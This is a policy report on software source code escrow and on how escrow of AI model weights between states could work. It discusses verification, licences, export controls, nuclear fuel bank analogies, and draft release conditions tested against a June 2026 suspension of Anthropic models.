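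| Level 4: full usability test | Runs the rebuilt software through a series of tests | Missing settings or data | Code that strangers would struggle to maintain |

A compile test at the licensor's office may succeed even if the deposit lacks a needed library, because a computer there already has it. Escode's *Independent Build Verification* describes a stricter test, in which Escode builds the software in a new environment outside the licensor's systems.

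Even code that compiles and runs may be too confusing to repair. Weigl and colleagues built a tool that measures how complex the code is and what share of it is explanatory comments. These measurements help a human reviewer find the parts most likely to cause trouble. They cannot prove that the code is maintainable, since the comments may be wrong.

The published failure rates come from Iron Mountain:

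- Over 76% of the deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete.
- 92% needed further input from the licensor before they would compile.
- 38% had no configuration or build instructions.

Iron Mountain sold the tests, so it had a reason to stress failures, and its page gives neither the dates nor the number of deposits. The figures also cover deposits that somebody paid to test, which the licensor could usually still correct, so we cannot tell from them how many released deposits failed. Still, the 92% figure is worrying for licensees that skip testing, because they will learn what is missing only after release, when the licensor may be gone.

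Even with a complete deposit, the customer needs someone to work on the code. Pillion advises customers to consider, before negotiating for escrow, whether they would be willing and able to maintain it. The Computer & Internet Lawyer suggests hiring the licensor's former programmers and sharing the cost with other licensees. AI may make the work easier. Codekeeper's *Your SS2/21 stressed exit plan, tested and on file* advertises up to four rebuilds a year by AI agents, which report anything missing so that the licensor can add it.

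### Making a bad deposit a release condition

A licensee can ask for a release condition that applies if the licensor misses an update or a deposit fails verification. Either failure is easy to prove with the agent's records, but the release gives the licensee only the outdated or defective deposit. For example, if the payroll licensor stops sending updates after version 6.0, the hospital receives version 6.0.

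ICANN's rule on missed deposits largely avoids this problem because registry operators send updates almost every day, so the last good copy is only about a week old. Software licensors might deposit code only once or twice a year.

For software, the condition is more useful as a threat, because a solvent licensor would probably rather send the correct files than lose the secrecy of an older version. The contract should therefore give the licensor a short cure period, perhaps 30 days. It could also require the licensor to deliver the missing material directly to the licensee if the condition is met, and let the licensee withhold part of its fee until a deposit passes. These terms work best while the licensor still has money and engineers.

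Under the procedure Weigl and colleagues describe, the agent rejects a deposit that fails verification, and the licensor submits a new one. The agent should keep the last version that passed until a replacement passes, because a failed update could otherwise leave the licensee with nothing.

### Present grants and later promises

The licensee also needs a licence to modify the code. These two clauses are adapted from Pillion's examples:

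| | Present grant | Promise to grant later |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | The licensor hereby grants the licensee a licence to use and modify the source code, which the licensee may exercise only after release. | The licensor shall grant the licensee a licence to use and modify the source code after release. |
| **Before release** | The licence exists, but the licensee cannot use it yet | There is no licence |
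| **A solvent licensor refuses to cooperate after release** | The licensee can start work | The licensee may need a court to order the grant |
| **The licensor files for bankruptcy before release** | Section 365(n) should preserve the licence | The trustee can argue that there is no licence to preserve |

Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* warns that a licence that begins only when the licensor files for bankruptcy is probably also unenforceable. The court in *Storm Technology* reached a similar result for a licence whose condition had not been met. A trustee might make the same argument against a present grant, since the licensee cannot use it before release. The clause should therefore make clear that the licence already exists and that only its use is delayed until release.

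The licensor gives up little by granting the licensee a licence that takes effect immediately, because the agent still holds the code. The Computer & Internet Lawyer recommends giving the agent a licence too, so that it can keep its right to copy and release the deposit if a bankruptcy trustee rejects the escrow agreement.

### What the licensee may do with the code

Meeker's model clause allows use only for "maintaining and correcting errors in the Software". The hospital could certainly repair a fault that paid nurses twice. Its right to add next year's tax rates is less clear, because the existing rates are not an error until the law changes. Adding a new type of employment contract would be even harder to call maintenance.

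A licensee should therefore ask for the right to keep the software current and useful, and to let contractors do the work. A hospital with no programmers gains very little from a release if it can't use contractors. The licensor may worry that improvements will become a rival product, but the licence can let the hospital make any change for its own use and forbid it to sell the result.

The right to use the source code normally lasts as long as the original licence, including renewals, according to The National Law Review's *Contract Corner* (2014). A perpetual licence therefore gives perpetual use of the source code. A hospital with a yearly licence must keep paying its licence fee to keep using the code, and it should make sure it can renew without the licensor's signature in case the licensor has closed.

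### Software on the licensor's servers

With software as a service (SaaS), the licensee uses a program over the internet and has no copy of its own. Kesslen and Satlin, in *Source Code Escrow Agreements Are Reaching for the Cloud*, explain why ordinary escrow works poorly for SaaS. Software on the hospital's own computers keeps running after the licensor closes, so the hospital can wait for the code. A SaaS program may stop at once, and the hospital may also lose access to its payroll records. A release condition that requires the licensor to have been out of business for 60 days would then be of little use.

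A SaaS deposit therefore needs the code, the licensee's data, and detailed instructions for rebuilding the servers. Some agents also keep a second copy of the service ready to run, which costs more but could get the hospital's payroll working again much sooner. The parties also need release conditions based on downtime. Licensors usually want these to cover only long or repeated outages, since service contracts often compensate customers for short ones.

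Kesslen and Satlin doubt that even this will always work, because moving a service to new servers could do more damage than the outage. (Moving an AI model raises further problems, since its weights are useless without suitable hardware.)

### Is escrow coming back?

Iron Mountain (2016) cites a poll, apparently from 2008, in which 62% of companies always or sometimes included escrow in their software agreements. By 2018 Meeker thought escrow had become much rarer, partly because of cloud services. She added that open-source software had led engineers to expect source code from the start, and warned that a licensor might now ask why the customer needed escrow at all.

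The Prudential Regulation Authority, the main UK supervisor of banks and insurers, tells firms in its guidance *SS2/21* to plan for the sudden failure of an important supplier and to test those plans as far as possible. The guidance lists escrow as one temporary measure firms should consider, but does not require it. According to Codekeeper, the regulator asked firms again in January 2026 to maintain and test these plans. This may increase demand for verified deposits more than for untested ones.

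Regulators signalled at a conference on 2 December 2026 that the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act could eventually cover specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). That would bring AI suppliers under closer supervision but would not necessarily make them use escrow.

Dependence on foreign cloud services has led to at least one arrangement that resembles escrow. In April 2025, Microsoft, which Out-Law used as an example of a company that would refuse escrow for its off-the-shelf products, promised to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland. It said it would give European partners the legal rights to use them if a court made it suspend services, but it did not mention an independent agent. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reported a continuity partnership with the German company Delos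 Cloud but did not mention the Swiss copies.

In June 2026, new US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its model Claude Fable 5. Terms.Law's *AI Vendor Shutdown Problem* explains that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone for 19 days. The escrow company Codekeeper soon used the episode to advertise its services in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*. Escode's *What is Software Escrow* now lists an "AI Escrow" service that covers model weights. These offers show that escrow agents expect demand, but they don't show whether many AI companies have agreed to make deposits.

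Escode's accounts suggest at most a modest recovery. NCC Group reported that Escode's revenue was £66.5 million in the year to September 2025, up 0.8% or 2.2% depending on the treatment of exchange rates. Verification revenue grew by 2.2% or 4.0%, but revenue from escrow contracts grew by 1.2% at most. NCC Group also attributed part of Escode's higher profit margin to price increases. If Escode charged more per contract and its contract revenue barely rose, it may well have had fewer contracts than the year before.

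## What changes when the parties are states and the deposit is AI weights?

Commercial escrow works best when the licensor has failed. An escrow of AI weights between states would have to work when the supplier can still provide the model but chooses not to, and when the supplier's government can rewrite the law that applies to the release.

General web searches turned up no proposal to put weights in escrow so that a state keeps access after a cutoff. Researchers have suggested escrow for another purpose and other ways to share weights. Apart from those proposals, the comparison with commercial escrow is inference.

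### What researchers have proposed

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses escrow as a way for the United States to reassure its adversaries. A country that expected American AI to threaten its survival might attack first. To make a promise of restraint believable, the United States could hand money, other assets or perhaps computing power to a third party, and get them back only if it kept the promise.

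Patell and Guest see three difficulties. First, if the agreement fixes a date for returning the assets, the United States could wait, collect them and then attack. It could avoid this problem by keeping AI chips indefinitely in a country it does not control and using them remotely, since the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Second, a deposit large enough to deter may be politically impossible, and powerful AI could make the United States so rich that the sum no longer matters. Third, a country strong enough to overrun its rivals might also take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today.

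Their escrow would demonstrate restraint rather than guarantee access, and they do not mention weights. With weights, the first difficulty mostly disappears, because a company can keep using its own copy of the model while another stays in escrow for years. The company would also have no reason to steal the deposit back, though its government might want to destroy the agent's copy before anyone could use it.

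Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss something closer to sharing models. They study AI chips sealed in tamper-proof enclosures with an extra processor that can check or restrict what the chip does. To stop one state from getting too far ahead, such a chip might refuse to run a new model until certain other states had received it. They think this would be hard to build without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider, and they expect that states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, perhaps for a market price.

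States could also train the model jointly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes such a project, led by the United States with its allies. Members could reach the finished model over a network, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model to give it dangerous capabilities.

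With network access, the members would risk being cut off, particularly since Belfield expects the United States to host the computers and make the main decisions. Delivering the weights would remove that risk for every model delivered. There would also be no release condition to argue about, because the members would have their copies before any dispute began.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes encrypting a joint project's weights and giving each founding member a part. This should stop one member from taking the model for itself. But if decryption requires every part, any member can also block the others by withholding its own, so the arrangement would protect against theft better than against loss of access.

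Writers who worry about access recommend remedies other than escrow. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, want dependent states to negotiate enforceable continuity guarantees and to store the weights of openly released models at home. Uppsala University (2026) describes a multinational partnership whose members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's own models. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, favours combining several import deals with domestic models that are somewhat behind the frontier. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the incentives researchers have proposed for joining an AI agreement and list joint research, benefit sharing and trade, but not escrow.

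### A supplier that chooses to stop

Suppose a small state's tax office uses a model from a company in a larger state, and the company has deposited the weights with an agent in a third country. The company is the licensor and the small state is the licensee. The larger state's government may not have signed anything, but it can order the company to stop providing the model.

A company that obeys such an order may not have breached its contract. According to Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models*, many AI vendors' standard terms allow them to suspend service when the law requires it. The terms often treat government orders as force majeure, an outside event that excuses a party from performing. A release condition that depended on breach could therefore go unmet in the case the tax office fears.

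The supplier will also be able to object, unlike a software licensor that has gone out of business. A government that has just ordered a cutoff has lawyers, diplomats and a strong reason to stop the release. It can time the cutoff, for instance by ordering the company to stop sending updates a year before it withdraws access.

On the other hand, escrow can deter a supplier that has a choice. An insolvent company cannot avoid failing just because failure will release its code, but a government has less to gain from a cutoff, or from threatening one, if it knows the tax office will then get the weights.

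A supplier might accept this loss of leverage to keep its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A credible escrow might persuade some states not to build or buy a rival model, but it would have to be more credible than the assurances about GPS.

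The strongest objection to releasing weights when a government cuts off access is that it may have done so because the model is dangerous. The American restrictions of June 2026 reportedly followed the discovery of a way around a model's safeguards against hacking. A cutoff may therefore be evidence that the weights are unsafe to hand over, whereas a software licensor's bankruptcy has no bearing on whether its code is safe. A supplier would probably insist on a security exception, but the escrow would give the recipient very little protection if the supplier alone could decide when the exception applied.

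### Export controls in place of the automatic stay

An export control can block a release of weights much as the automatic stay can block a release of source code, but the dependent state has much less recourse. A licensee can ask a disinterested bankruptcy judge to lift the stay, whereas a dependent state would have to apply for an export licence from the government that had just cut off its access.

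Moving the deposit abroad helps only partly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the June 2026 order covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Under a similar order, an agent in Geneva would need an American licence to hand the weights to a foreign tax office, even if the file had been in Switzerland for years. The agent could ignore the order, but that would be a serious risk if it had American staff, customers or bank accounts.

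Even depositing the weights may need permission. In January 2025 the United States put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. It withdrew that rule in May, before the main obligations took effect, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the legal powers behind it remain. A dependent state would want the licence for the deposit to cover the later release as well.

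The supplier state could promise the other state in a treaty not to block a release, but it could still pass a conflicting law that its companies might have to obey. An international tribunal could rule against the supplier state if both states had agreed to accept the tribunal's decisions, but it could not send officers to collect the weights from the company.

Release is therefore safer if it needs nothing further from the supplier. The tax office could keep the encrypted weights on its own servers from the start, leaving only a short decryption key to release. The company, the agent and the tax office could each hold a share of the key, with any two shares enough to decrypt the file. The agent and the tax office could then open it without the company, but the tax office could not open it alone. If all three shares were required, the company's government could prevent release by ordering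 the company to withhold its share.

This would put the dependent state in nearly the same position as the Department of Justice in *Inslaw*, which already had the software when the licensor went bankrupt. But the agent would still have to be willing to hand over its share.

### Money as a substitute

Damages would help the tax office even less than they help a software licensee. The company may owe nothing under its standard terms, and the company's government will not pay a foreign judgment unless it chooses to.

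The parties could collect the money in advance. *Smart treaties* (2025) describes software that would pay penalties automatically when a state broke an agreement. The software could pay out only what the states had already staked, so it would in effect be an automatic escrow account. The difficulty is again the amount, because if a government believes that a cutoff is worth $10 billion to its security, the loss of a $1 billion stake will not deter it.

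A smaller stake could still be useful if it paid for a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computers to run models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A $200 million stake would do little to deter a great power, but it might buy the tax office the machines it needed if someone were still willing to sell them.

### Weights that nobody can recall

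After a wrongful release of software, a tribunal can order the licensee to destroy its copies. A state could promise to delete a set of weights, but nobody could be sure that it had kept no copy. In *FilmFlex* the licensor worried that engineers could not "unlearn" its know-how, whereas a state that received the weights would have the whole working product.

Licence terms offer limited protection against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's openly released models despite a licence that prohibited it. An escrow would release the weights to one state instead of the public, so the supplier would at least know whom to blame. But the supplier might have little power over that state, especially if relations were already bad enough to cause a cutoff.

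A recipient can also remove a model's safeguards with further training. Even if the recipient state is honest and entitled to the weights, thieves could steal them. The earlier comparison of a hospital's losses with a licensor's assumed that a rightful release causes no harm. That assumption fails between states, so a supplier has reason to resist release even when the release condition has plainly occurred.

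Special hardware might reduce the risk. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests encrypting weights so that only particular devices can decrypt them, and allowing a model to run only with certain safeguards in place. The tax office could then use the model without seeing the raw weights. But if the supplier could switch the devices off remotely, the tax office would again be exposed to a cutoff. Aarne and Petrie think the supplier could share the weights irrevocably and the recipient could use them privately.

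The same researchers warn that an attacker might need to break only one device to extract a model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state. Until more secure hardware exists, a supplier should assume that a released model can be copied.

### What the deposit must include

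*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers who release models openly may share only the weights, or may add training data, training code and documentation. The dependent state needs more than the weights but less than the full set. This list adapts the contents of a software deposit to a model that the tax office has so far used over a network.

| Item | Why the tax office needs it |
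|---|---|
| Weights of the exact version in use | Its systems may behave differently with another version |
| Code for running the model, including the part that converts text into the units it processes | The weights do nothing on their own |
| Settings and connections to other software | The same model can give different results with different settings |
| Safeguards that run outside the model, such as filters on requests | The company runs these on its own servers, so the weights do not contain them |
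| Test questions with recorded answers | They help show whether the deposit matches the service |
| Instructions and code for further training | The tax office will have to adapt the model when tax law changes |
| A present grant to run and modify the model and to use contractors | The weights may be of little lawful use without permission |

The original training data and the full training code would matter much less, because few dependent states could afford to repeat the training. The company would also guard these materials most closely.

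The escrow agent cannot hold the hardware, which is the most expensive requirement. Woodward and Rogoyski call possession of weights "necessary but not sufficient". Their example is Kimi K3, an openly released Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Its developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips. If those chips also come from the supplier state, a second export control could make the deposit useless. The tax office should therefore have them installed before it needs them.

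Checking a deposited model is harder than checking deposited software, because the tax office has no copy of the model to compare it with. The escrow agent could send the same questions to the deposited model and the live service, but a model's answers can vary between runs, and a slightly weaker version might pass the test.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter check, in which secure hardware confirms that the weights being tested are the ones the company has deployed. Some forms of verification would also need a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which they call "a tall order".

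The agent would need far better security than a commercial escrow company, because foreign intelligence services would want what it holds. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Only the top two are meant to stop a determined state. Giving the agent only a share of the key would reduce the damage from a break-in.

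### How quickly a deposit ages

Old source code becomes less useful when the licensee's other systems change. Old weights have the additional problem that better models keep appearing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone could match a two-year-old deposit with an eighth of the computing power originally used to train it.

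The deposit also competes with models that anyone can download. If the best open models are eight months behind the supplier's, a ten-month-old deposit may be less capable than an open one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need open models because a vendor cannot withdraw them. A state that is content with an open model can store a copy today, without needing an escrow agent or a release condition, or risking a dispute over release.

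Escrow is therefore most useful where open models are not good enough. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says countries may still want assured access to frontier AI for a few exceptional capabilities. Cyber defence is a plausible case. A British and American government assessment, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But a supplier would be least willing to release these exceptional capabilities, and an old deposit would lose its advantage in them fastest.

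The tax office only needs its existing systems to keep working, and a model that read tax forms well last year can probably still do so. The office could therefore benefit from a deposit a year or two old even if better models exist, because switching to one of them would mean retesting every system built on the old model.

### Which release conditions still matter

| Release condition | Between states |
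|---|---|
| The supplier state's insolvency | Loses its point. A government can default on its debts, but no trustee takes over its property, and the AI company may be unaffected |
| The AI company's insolvency or closure | Still matters, and ordinary insolvency law applies to the company |
| Retirement of the model | Still matters, since a company may withdraw a model for purely commercial reasons |
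| Breach of support duties | Still matters, but may not cover a cutoff ordered by a government |
| Withdrawal of access | Becomes the main condition |
| Failure to update the deposit | Becomes much more important, because it can come before a cutoff |

The company could realistically fail. Woodward and Rogoyski describe AI developers as commercially fragile because these companies borrow far ahead of their earnings, though they think a failing developer would more likely be bought than disappear. If an American developer went bankrupt, the tax office could rely on section 365(n), since weights probably qualify as trade secrets. But it would face the same doubts as a hospital about whether a court would enforce a release condition based on the bankruptcy filing itself. The tax office's government might also have to negotiate with the supplier state, which could object to the release even if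 the trustee did not.

As with software, a release after missed updates yields only the old version, but weights go out of date faster. If the company last updated the deposit 18 months before the cutoff, the tax office might recover a model it had already stopped using. A missed update would be more useful as an early warning, so that the tax office had time to find another supplier while it still had access.

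Withdrawal of access is easier to observe than neglected support, because the tax office will know within minutes that the model has stopped responding. The difficult cases are partial withdrawals, in which a supplier might slow the service, refuse its newest model while leaving an older one running, or offer to restore access in return for a trade concession. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a government can restore access selectively and attach conditions to it. If the release condition required a complete cutoff, the supplier could do all of these things without triggering release.

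## How could release conditions for AI weights held between states be worded?

The simplest condition would release the weights after the recipient's users had been unable to use the model for a set number of days, regardless of who cut off access or why. Both sides could check the count, but the weights would sometimes be released even when the supplier had a good reason for the cutoff. The drafts below are therefore a starting point for negotiation. They draw on the commercial cases and on nuclear fuel agreements, and no known treaty contains them.

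### Rules from the earlier cases

The tax office in the earlier example uses a model from a company in a larger state, and an agent in a third country holds the weights.

The release condition should describe the loss of access and leave out its cause. In a US bankruptcy, section 365(e)(1) can make a condition unenforceable if it is based on the filing, but not if it is based on failed support. Between states, the reason is that loss of access is easier to prove than its cause. Amazon waited 153 days without a ruling on whether Exari had breached their licence. A tax office could wait far longer if it had to prove what a foreign cabinet intended, but a log of failed requests would show at once that the model had stopped responding.

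Only one document should list the conditions. FilmFlex's main contract was more generous than its escrow agreement and Bluberi's was stricter, and in both cases a judge had to decide which document applied. Rose pointed out that FilmFlex's contract also put one release condition, the service of a termination notice, in a different clause from the others. An escrow between states would need a treaty, a contract between the company and the tax office, and an agreement with the agent. The treaty could list the conditions in an annex, and the other two documents could refer to it.

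"Access" should be defined by what the user must be able to do. FilmFlex won its argument about the word partly because its contract defined source code by what was needed to use and modify the software. For a model, the definition should cover which version the tax office can use, how quickly it responds, and which staff can use it.

The company should grant the licence at signing, to avoid the result in *Storm Technology*, where the licence had not begun when the licensor went bankrupt. The supplier state should give its export permission early for the same reason. Two nuclear fuel agreements differ on when this happens. Russia keeps a fuel reserve for other states, and its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reprinted in UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), commits it to issuing export licences after the IAEA asks for fuel. A British-led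 model agreement, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), has the export licence attached, and the supplier state issues it before any problem arises. This is closer to a grant at signing and leaves the supplier less to do in a crisis, though a government could still revoke the export licence.

The objection period should be short. SourceFile's 30 days would be too long for a tax office with no working model. ICANN's registry operators, by contrast, cannot delay a release. Five days may be a reasonable compromise if the licensor can object only that the count is wrong or that a listed exception applies. An arbitrator named in advance could then have ten days to rule.

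Finally, a missed update should itself be a release condition. FilmFlex's contract required a new deposit after every material change to the code and at least every three months. ICANN acts after eight days without a valid full deposit. Models change less often than registry data, so a period of weeks would suit them better.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has written criteria for releasing uranium from a reserve it holds for member states. It owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for reactor fuel, at a plant in Kazakhstan. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that deliveries in October and December 2019 filled the store. A member state that cannot get fuel may ask for some, and the IAEA's Director General decides whether the request meets five published criteria. The second column below is an analogy.

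| IAEA criterion | Possible counterpart for weights |
|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a power plant | The tax office's users have lost access for a set number of days |
| The state cannot get the uranium from the market, another state or any other source | No substitute model on an agreed list is available |
| The latest IAEA report found no diversion of declared nuclear material | The latest inspection found no unauthorised copies or forbidden uses |
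| The IAEA's Board is not considering any safeguards issue about the state | No misuse case is open against the tax office |
| The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement | The state accepts inspection of the machines that would run the weights |

The first criterion improves on a 2009 proposal, which limited the bank to disruptions unrelated to "technical or commercial considerations". Goldschmidt (2009), in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, doubted that the Director General could judge whether a disruption met that condition, because the IAEA does not know the terms of fuel contracts and a tribunal might need months or years to interpret them. The published criterion no longer requires anyone to rule out a commercial dispute, although it does not define "exceptional".

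Russia's reserve keeps the older test but makes it easier to pass. A claim succeeds on "prima facie evidence" (evidence that is enough unless rebutted) if there is no clear information to the contrary. A weights escrow could use the same standard and accept the agent's record of failed requests unless the licensor produced clear evidence against it.

Neither fuel reserve sets a number of days for deciding on a release. A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, so a few weeks of deliberation may do no harm, but a tax office that lost access to an AI model it relied on would be disrupted immediately. The decision-maker's independence matters for both fuel and AI weights. Russia's agreement lets the IAEA's Director General release fuel without asking the agency's Board, whose members may include the states that stopped the supply.

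The second criterion is harder to apply to AI models. Enriched uranium has to meet an industry standard, so one supplier's product can replace another's. Two models that score equally well on general tests may still produce different results from the same tax form. The parties would have to agree on a list of substitutes in advance and retest them as models changed.

Three of the five criteria concern the recipient's own conduct. Goldschmidt found that a state could meet them for its declared material while hiding material it had never declared. This problem would be worse for inspectors of AI weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

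By August 2024 no state had asked the bank for uranium, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The criteria are still a good source of wording, but they don't show how a contested release would go.

### Four sample conditions

These conditions are illustrations, and their numbers are only a first bid. They use two definitions:

- **Access** means that the tax office's authorised users, whatever their nationality, can send requests to the named version of the model and get complete answers within 60 seconds.
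- A **lost day** is a day, from midnight to midnight UTC, on which more than 10% of those users had no access for over five hours.

The licensee would be entitled to the deposit in any of these cases:

1. **Continuous loss.** There are 14 lost days in a row, whatever the cause, and the licensee notified the licensor by the third.
2. **Repeated loss.** There are 21 lost days in any period of 90 days.
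3. **Early withdrawal.** The licensor announces that it will withdraw the named version before the guaranteed date. The licensee gives notice, and within 30 days the licensor has neither postponed the withdrawal nor offered a successor that passes the agreed tests.
4. **Missed update.** The licensor has offered the licensee a new version for 30 days without depositing a copy that passes verification, and does not do so within 14 days of the agent's notice.

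The second condition stops a supplier from easily evading the first. A supplier that restored the service for one day in every fourteen would never reach 14 lost days in a row, but it would reach 21 lost days in total on the 22nd day.

The fourth is mainly an early warning, since it would release only the last version that passed verification.

None of the conditions mentions insolvency. If the company closed and the service stopped, the first condition would be met, so there would be no need to define when a business has ceased to operate.

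If the service returns before the agent has released the weights and then works for seven days, the request should lapse. Nobody can recall released weights, so this rule is more lenient to the licensor than the one suggested earlier for software, under which a cure counts only if it comes before the request. The lost days would still count towards the second condition.

### Exceptions a supplier would demand

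A supplier would want an exception for outages. The 14-day threshold already excludes almost all of them, so the exception only needs to cover disasters such as a fire in a data centre. It could pause the count for up to 14 days if an independent engineer confirmed the physical damage.

The conditions can also easily allow for routine retirement, since a company cannot run every old model forever. The third condition lets the company withdraw a version after the guaranteed date, or earlier if a successor passes the tests. The first two conditions would need wording that keeps such a withdrawal from counting as lost days.

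Suspension for the tax office's own breach is more difficult. A supplier should be able to cut off a customer that stops paying or passes its access to the army in breach of the contract. But if an accusation were enough to stop the count of lost days, a supplier could make one whenever it cut off access. The British-led model agreement suspends the export licence for as long as the IAEA's Director General cannot confirm that the recipient is eligible, so the supplier's opinion is not decisive. For weights, the licensor could send its evidence to the arbitrator on the day it suspends access. If the arbitrator rejected the accusation, the lost days would count from the start of the suspension.

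The supplier's government would also insist on a security exception. The same model agreement lets it revoke the licence only where its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require this. A similar clause for weights could stop the count for up to 21 days if the government acted under a standard it had published before the cutoff and explained the danger to the arbitrator in confidence. After 21 days the count would start even if the danger remained, because without that limit the parties would again be arguing about motives.

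### Testing the drafts on June 2026

The American restrictions on two Anthropic models are a useful test because their dates are clear. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defence partners on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, it received an order to keep foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone.

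On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The models returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about 19.

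Suppose a foreign tax office had relied on Fable 5, the agent held the model's weights, and no exception applied. The table compares the 14-day threshold with a 30-day one.

| | 14 lost days | 30 lost days |
|---|---|---|
| First lost day | 13 June | 13 June |
| Release condition met | End of 26 June | Would have been the end of 12 July |
| Licensee's request | 27 June | None |
| Release if the licensor does not object | 3 July | None |
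| Service returns | 1 July | 1 July |
| Result | Condition met, but the request lapses | Condition never met |

Neither threshold would have released the weights. Under demand release, however, the 14-day version would have given them to the tax office on 27 June, four days before the service came back. The cutoff produced 18 lost days, so three more by 10 September would have met the second condition.

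The definition of a day matters when the margin is so small. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic suspended access a day after the order, while Anthropic's statement is dated 12 June. When the order arrived, it was already 13 June in Helsinki. Counting whole UTC days avoids the problem, because the first whole day is 13 June on either account.

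Whether the partial restoration ended the count of days depends on whose access the clause covers. The letter of 26 June cleared about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), and Chatham House notes that all of them were American. If the count ended simply when "access is restored", the licensor could argue that it had ended for Mythos 5 on the fourteenth day. Under the draft definition, the count would have continued because no foreign agency's users had regained access. A clause based on access by "nationals" would also have produced the wrong result. The letter covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so a citizen of the tax office's country who worked for one of them could have used the model while the tax office could not.

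The clause should treat an outage as over when service works again, not when permission is granted. A day after the letter, Axios reported that Anthropic was still restoring the approved organisations' access. On 30 June the company was still discussing wider access for its foreign Mythos partners with the government, and it did not mention them separately in its notice of 1 July. Any partner still without access at the end of 12 July would have met even the 30-day threshold, although the controls had ended.

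A condition based on the cause of the cutoff would have been hard to apply. Anthropic said that the order gave no specific details, and called it a misunderstanding. Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Axios reported that the administration complained Anthropic had not taken a warning about its safeguards seriously. A month later, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. An arbitrator asked whether the cutoff was "political" would have had to weigh all of these explanations.

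Listing legal measures in the release condition would have worked no better. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously told companies that remote access to software was not an export. Anthropic had no export licence to lose, so a condition requiring "revocation of an export licence" would not have been met.

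The episode also shows how a carelessly worded exception could defeat the condition. To rule out ordinary outages, a supplier might ask to exclude any interruption that affects all its customers equally. That exception would have covered the June cutoff, which affected everyone, including the US National Security Agency, according to Nextgov.

The security exception would probably not have applied, because it requires a published standard. On 18 June, four members of Congress were still asking in a letter what standards the department had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If the exception had applied, the count would have started on 4 July, after the service had returned.

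The test is artificial in one respect, because the models had been available for only three days when the order came. No tax office could have built its systems on them by then, and the fourth condition would have given the company weeks more to deposit them. A real escrow would have held an older model, and Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout.

### Narrow conditions or broad ones

The supplier's best argument for narrow release conditions is that a released model lacks any protection the company adds from outside. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards, so depositing the weights of the public product could mean depositing most of the restricted one. Anthropic dealt with the reported weakness by training a better classifier, a separate AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and weights released on 27 June would not have included it.

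A short threshold would also force a government that is still investigating to either restore a model it considers unsafe or see a foreign state receive the weights. In June the investigation and repair took 18 days, and a more serious flaw could take longer.

Suppliers would also worry about false claims. FilmFlex could meet one of its own release conditions whenever it liked, and a tax office that wanted the weights could block its own connection and report 14 days of lost access. The agent should therefore send its own test requests, using the tax office's credentials, over a line that the tax office does not control.

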